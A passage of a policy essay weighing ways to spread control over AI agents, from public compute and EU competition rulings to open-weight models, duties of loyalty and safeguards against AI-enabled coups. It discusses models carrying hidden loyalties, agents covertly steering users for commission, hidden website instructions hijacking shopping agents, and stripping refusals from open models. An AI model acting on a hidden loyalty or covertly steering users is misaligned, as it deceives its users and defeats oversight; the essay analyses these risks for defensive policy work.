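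Suppose a city lets agents decide who receives housing benefit. Residents are worse off if they can't get a person to hear their complaints. But the city can hire people to make the decisions again as long as it has its own copy of the records, the right to end the contract, and some staff who know how to do the work. If it loses all three, returning to human decisions could take years, though other cities could still help.

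AI agents could make a national coup much harder to reverse. Past dictators have fallen when workers went on strike, soldiers changed sides or close allies turned against them. Forethought argues that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could survive all of these, and could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup. That would be possible only if agents could already run the economy and the army without these people.

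## Ways to spread control, and what they cost

Most proposals for spreading control target one part of the infrastructure, such as chips, models or the websites that agents need to use. These proposals often depend on each other. For example, a start-up with a free model still needs chips to run it on, and its agent still needs access to apps like WhatsApp.

### Public computing capacity

Kapoor and colleagues want liberal democracies to develop public AI models and make computing power affordable, so that people can run agents that no platform company controls. They expect that, for some time, good agents will need more computing power than a phone or laptop has. A public body could own or rent chips and sell time on them cheaply to researchers and small companies.

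Even a fairly small public programme could support many agents. Huawei's Horinger data centre has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. About 32,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would provide the same computing power and could run about 1.6 million agents at once, under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI. If a public data centre of that size cost about as much as Horinger, it would cost less than 1% of the $770 billion that Epoch AI projected the hyperscalers would invest in 2026. Electricity, staff and replacement chips would cost extra.

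At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have run about ten times as many agents as a public data centre of this size, so the public centre would be more of a fallback than a competitor. The government would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for chips. It would also gain a provider's power to decide who may run agents and to read their records, and it could use that power against a newspaper that criticised it. An independent body that allocated computing time under published rules would reduce this danger. Kapoor and colleagues argue for public compute in principle but give no results from an existing programme.

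### Competition law for cloud services

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated the first cloud services under the Act, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

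The Act normally covers services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. Cloud companies had escaped designation because they sell mainly to organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore spent a year investigating the two companies' market position. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission found proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI was strengthening the companies' position.

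Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. They must let customers transfer their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between the software services available through their clouds. A company could then move its agents' notes and records to another provider more easily. But it would still need a provider with spare chips, and the Act doesn't increase the supply of chips.

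Few of the Act's other duties fit cloud services well, and the Commission is still investigating whether it needs to change them. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. Microsoft's objection has merit for AI, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, even though it has only about 14% of the world's cloud market.

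Antitrust authorities could go further and stop one company from combining chips, cloud services, models and agents. The company would then find it harder to use its strength in one business to favour another. Separating the businesses could also raise costs, since a company that designs chips and models together can fit each to the other. Kapoor and colleagues doubt such a separation will happen soon in the United States, where the government has rarely won major antitrust cases against platform companies.

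### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back from people who have downloaded them. Kapoor and colleagues think open-weight models are probably essential for agents that serve only their users, because a company that builds on a closed model could lose access if the model's owner changed its strategy.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, a gap about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It may not matter for routine work, but it matters to a bank trying to find flaws in its software before criminals with a newer model do.

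Open-weight models are often cheaper, but most customers still choose closed ones. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much as open ones per unit of use.

Brookings says customers pay more for closed models because of lock-in. When OpenAI changed how customers could access GPT-3.5, for example, hundreds of applications faced expensive changes. But customers may also pay more because closed models do better on hard tasks, or because they don't want to manage the machines themselves. Publishing good models hasn't been enough to spread the market's revenue widely.

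The supply of new open-weight models also depends on a few companies and governments. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Meta or Google could use licence terms to forbid agents that take business from their platforms, and that Chinese developers must follow their government's rules. If these companies stopped publishing models, people could keep using the old ones, but those would fall further behind each month.

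### Neutrality rules for model providers

Ramzanali and Wheeler have proposed rules to American legislators that would forbid model providers from discriminating unfairly among customers in price, speed or quality. Under these rules, a provider couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it, or use a customer's data to copy that customer's product. Governments once placed similar duties on railways and telephone companies, but nobody has yet tested the proposed rules on AI models.

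Charging everyone the same price might not protect competitors. Suppose a provider charges every coding company £8 per task to use its model, and sells its own coding agent for £9 per task. A start-up with £2 of other costs per task would have to charge at least £10 to cover its costs. The provider could truthfully say it charged its own coding division £8 too, but that payment never leaves the company. A regulator would therefore have to examine the provider's costs and final prices as well as its price list.

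A provider could also avoid the rule by keeping its best model for its own products and selling outsiders only an older one. Requiring providers to sell every model would prevent this, but would make it harder to test a dangerous model with a few customers first. The rule would also need exceptions for crime and for shortages of computing capacity, and a regulator would have to judge whether a claimed shortage was genuine. Anthropic, for example, gave a shortage as one of its reasons for cutting off Windsurf.

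### Buying from several suppliers

A customer can reduce its dependence on one provider without waiting for new laws. In the earlier example, standby capacity more than halved the work a company lost after a cut-off. The company would have to pay for that capacity and test its agents on more than one model.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, mainly to guard against hidden loyalties. If each provider's model has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty, a force equipped by a single provider has a 5% chance of being entirely compromised. If three providers each equip a third of the force, and their risks are independent, the chance that the whole force is compromised falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one part is compromised rises to 14%.

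A third of an army might be enough for a coup, since some have succeeded with a few battalions. The army could instead require two providers' models to approve any use of force. The chance that both had hidden loyalties would then be 0.25%, but a fault in either model could stop a legitimate operation. The 0.25% figure would also be too low if the loyalties were related, for example because one person had tampered with both models.

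### The Digital Markets Act and AI assistants

An interoperability duty requires a company to let competitors' products work with its own. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI assistants access to many of the Android features used by its own assistant, Gemini. Users will be able to activate their preferred assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi.

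About 60% of people in the EU use Android, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Users should start to benefit from the guidance in July 2027, so its effect on competition is still unknown. A separate order requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search, in January 2027.

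Google won some control over who gets access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that the final order lets Google require certification for five of the most useful features, including reading data across apps and operating the screen for the user. Google can run the certification itself or approve someone else to do it. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious, immediate harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper choose which companies could benefit.

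*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safeguards built into phones. An agent that can operate the screen could do a lot of damage, so some certification makes sense. But Google competes with the assistants it would certify, and a condition such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" leaves it a lot of discretion. An independent certifier would avoid this conflict of interest.

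The European Commission decided in April 2026 not to add generative AI to the Digital Markets Act as a separate category. According to its *DMA Review*, the Commission will instead consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category already in the Act. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that no company has yet been designated in that category. So the Act now covers agents mainly when they depend on a gatekeeper's other services.

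The Act's older duties have had mixed results. Some smaller browsers gained users after phones began showing a choice of browser, and about 40 developers built services that use gatekeepers' tools for transferring data. But developers who wanted to run alternative app stores often met technical and contractual barriers. Enforcement can also be slow. Google had to comply fully from March 2024, but the Commission didn't fine it until July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes penalties for favouring Google's own services in search and restricting how businesses could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its app store.

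### A right of access for users' agents

The Digital Markets Act protects competition on a few very large platforms. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues for a broader right that would let people use an agent of their choice to reach their data and the online services they depend on. A shop could then refuse a customer for committing fraud but not just for using an agent. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for agents and could benefit from such a right.

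Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents' access to the pages people use, and perhaps require platforms to provide APIs for authorised agents. A ban on blocking would go further than the Ninth Circuit's decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity, which left Amazon free to block agents by technical means.

The ACCESS Act, a US bill, would make large platforms provide an interface through which outside agents could examine, and potentially remove, personal data that the platforms hold about a user. Senators first drafted it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm gained unauthorised access to millions of Facebook users' data. The scandal is also a reason for caution, because a dishonest agent could request access and misuse the data. Platforms would need to check that the user had given permission and let the user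 withdraw it.

Websites would also have to pay to serve agents that never buy anything. The law could exempt small websites, or let every website set limits and charges for agents as long as they applied equally to its own.

### Seats and a right of challenge for users

Gamba and colleagues want users' representatives to have a formal role in writing the rules for agents. Seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board would give those representatives little say over the Model Context Protocol, because its lead maintainers make the final decisions.

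A right of challenge would give users more influence over the protocol, though the maintainers would still write it. If the maintainers rejected the consumer group's proposal about personal data, for example, they might have to publish their reasons within 60 days. An independent panel could send the decision back if the maintainers had ignored a serious effect on users.

Such a panel could delay urgent security fixes, so maintainers would need the power to make those first and defend them afterwards. Companies might also fund friendly "user groups" to challenge competitors' proposals. The best evidence that a formal route helps comes from robo-advisers, whose critics could turn to regulators but didn't always succeed. Users would still lack the public information and independent infrastructure that Gamba and colleagues also consider necessary.

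### What companies will build without help

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alan Chan argues that governments don't have to build most of the systems agents need, mainly because companies will build whatever makes their agents more attractive to customers.

| Infrastructure | Examples | Will companies build it unaided? |
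|---|---|---|
| Ways for users to control their agents | Spending limits, previews, undo buttons | Mostly yes, because customers want them |
| Ways for agents to deal with websites and each other | Communication protocols, reputation systems | Mostly yes, because agents are more useful with them |
| Checks against official IDs | A business proving who it is to a supplier | Only if governments open their verification systems |
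| Protection against widespread failures | Shared monitoring, emergency limits on agents | Perhaps too little |

Customers are less likely to pay for protection against widespread failures because much of the benefit goes to other people. If many shops use the same company's agent to order stock, an attacker could hijack all of those agents by hiding instructions on one supplier's website. Finance had similar problems. American regulators standardised emergency halts in share trading after the 1987 crash, and the United States created a council to monitor risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

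Chan thinks only one of these gaps, access to official ID systems, clearly requires government action now. For the rest, he recommends that agencies test whether infrastructure is secure, works equally well for all agents and connects with competing systems. If they find serious problems, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate those companies, or set up a trusted institution to do the work.

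Chan saw no evidence yet that companies were favouring certain agents or making their systems incompatible. Meta's ban on competing assistants in WhatsApp is now evidence that the owner of a gateway may favour its own assistant. Chan's caution about governments is still reasonable, since they may lack technical skill and people may avoid a government system that could be used to watch them. His analysis concerns whether useful infrastructure will exist, but companies could build all of it and still have too much power over who uses it.

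### Agent advocates and a duty of loyalty

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "agent advocate" for an agent that its user controls and that acts only in the user's interests. It might run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud, where a platform couldn't read its records. The woman in Leeds could use one to compare hotels without a booking company collecting her searches or choosing which hotels she saw. Most people wouldn't build their own, but small companies could build them from open-weight models.

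Agent advocates could also make it easier to leave a platform. One might collect posts from several social media sites into a single feed, or connect friends who use different messaging apps. To make this safe, Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that describe an agent's abilities and link it to someone responsible for it, and clearinghouses that check agents' transactions for fraud.

They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. That may be too optimistic, since Network Solutions gained a very valuable position just by registering domain names. Several competing clearinghouses that accepted each other's checks would be safer than one.

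Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will be loyal to its user. Even an honest company could train an agent that misunderstands what its user wants, and a company that began by serving users could later start taking commissions. Earlier attempts to decentralise online services have often failed. Kapoor and colleagues accept these problems but argue that agents could succeed because they can work across platforms without everyone else having to switch first.

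A legal duty of loyalty would apply even to AI agents made by large platforms. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that AI agents that do the work of human agents, such as estate agents or lawyers, should owe their users the same duties. If an AI agent secretly recommended a worse hotel because its maker earned a commission, the user could sue the maker.

Steering would be hard to detect. If an agent's maker earns £8 from each booking it steers and auditors detect one in 100, the penalty for each detected booking would have to exceed £800 to make steering unprofitable. Better records would make detection more likely, so a smaller penalty would be enough. Robo-advisers' fiduciary duty didn't remove every conflict of interest, so a duty of loyalty for agents probably wouldn't either.

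Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. An agent that would do anything for its user might help a fraudster, or mislead a hotel it was bargaining with. Lawyers face this problem too, so the law forbids them to lie to a court for a client. Agents would need similar limits, and whoever set those limits would keep some power over every user.

### Safeguards against a coup

Spreading chips and models wouldn't stop a president from buying loyal agents from every supplier. Forethought therefore recommends safeguards inside AI companies and governments. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert hidden loyalties into models. Governments would organise military AI so that no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Some orders could require approval from several senior officials.

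An agent could help with a plan spread across hundreds of conversations while looking innocent in each one. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep records of how people use their models and review them for suspicious patterns. Employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties should know what the most capable models can do and who is using them.

Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would need to examine a model's internal workings, training data and training code, because the model could behave perfectly in ordinary tests. The methods for doing this are still immature. Companies could also divide training among several teams and have more than one person review every change, so that an executive couldn't tamper with a model alone.

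A company could also create a digital fingerprint of a finished model by running its parameters through a program that produces a short code, then storing the code in several places. If anyone later changed the parameters, the program would produce a different code. This would detect tampering after training, but not a loyalty that someone put into the model during training.

Forethought recommends different levels of access for different abilities:

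- Several government bodies should oversee military abilities, which shouldn't be widely available.
- People who protect important systems should get powerful hacking abilities first.
- Employees and auditors should have the AI research abilities they need to detect hidden loyalties.
- Most people should have access to help with planning and strategy.

These safeguards would slow companies down, and a leader who wanted power could try to remove them. Forethought argues that removing them would be harder if several institutions had to agree, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. But nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so the safeguards are untested against one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard it may be for a company to impose limits on its own government.

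### When spreading AI makes it more dangerous

The strongest reason to keep some AI in few hands is that a capable model can help people commit fraud, break into computers or develop weapons. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a year, independently of the others. If n organisations have it, the chance that at least one misuses it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Organisations with the model | Chance of at least one misuse in a year |
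|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

How much this matters depends on the harm the model could do. A few more misuses may be acceptable for the sake of giving thousands of honest organisations access if the model can only send spam, but even one could be too many if it can help someone start an epidemic. The calculation also leaves out the danger that an organisation with sole access to the model could use it to dominate everyone else. Giving several others access would reduce that danger.

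Open-weight models pose a particular problem because their developers can't monitor how people use them. Anyone with enough skill can retrain a model to remove its refusals. If developers discover a serious flaw, they can publish a better version but can't make everyone stop using the old one, as the provider of a hosted agent can. Running an agent advocate in an encrypted cloud would sacrifice some of that protection for privacy.

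Concentrating control of AI also creates safety problems. A fault at one large provider can affect all its customers at once. For example, a three-day Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted healthcare, schools and policing. A company with the only powerful model could also misuse it, and no one else would have a comparable model to detect or resist the attack.

Restricting access to a closed model may limit who has its abilities for only the few months that open-weight models take to catch up. A government could ban its own companies from publishing dangerous open-weight models, but companies in other countries might still publish them. To keep an ability restricted for years, the main countries that develop open-weight models would have to agree on limits.

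Governments could respond by putting all the most advanced AI development into one national project. That might improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but it would also give a few officials control over abilities that nobody else had. Forethought recommends against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government built one anyway, the legislature, independent auditors and other companies would need enough access to know what the project was doing and enough authority to stop it.

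For most AI abilities, wide access is easier to defend because misuse would do limited harm. For the most dangerous ones, Forethought's approach of sharing them among several institutions that watch each other seems better than either publishing them or leaving them with one company. Someone would still have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish, and a company could exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors.

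### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Control it would weaken | Evidence so far | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Chip owners' power to choose who runs agents | A proposal, with no results to judge | The government chooses instead |
| Cloud competition rules | Lock-in to one cloud provider | First EU designations in December 2026, too recent to judge | Easier switching doesn't help if chips are scarce |
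| Open-weight models | A provider's power to cut off or watch users | Good models exist, but closed ones earn 96% of revenue | Nobody can monitor or recall them |
| Neutrality rules | A provider's power to harm competitors that use its model | Used for older networks, untested on AI models | Providers keep their best models to themselves |
| Several suppliers | Dependence on one provider | Some agents already offer a choice | Higher costs, and suppliers may share a weakness |
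| Interoperability and access rights | Gateways' power to exclude agents | Mixed results from older EU duties | Dishonest agents gain access to private data |
| Users' right of challenge | Control of protocols by large companies | Partial success in financial regulation | Delay, or capture by companies |
| Agent advocates and a duty of loyalty | Makers' power to steer users | Conflicts of interest persist among robo-advisers | Loyal agents help users harm others |
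| Safeguards against coups | Leaders' control of AI workforces | Early research, untested in a crisis | Leaders remove them |

Some of these proposals would conflict with each other. A strict neutrality rule could stop a provider from giving hospitals a new security model before its other customers. A right of access for every agent would make it harder for websites to require credentials, while a strict credential system could shut out the small companies that the right was meant to help. Lawmakers would have to decide which exceptions to allow, and the companies with the most lawyers would be well placed to use those exceptions.
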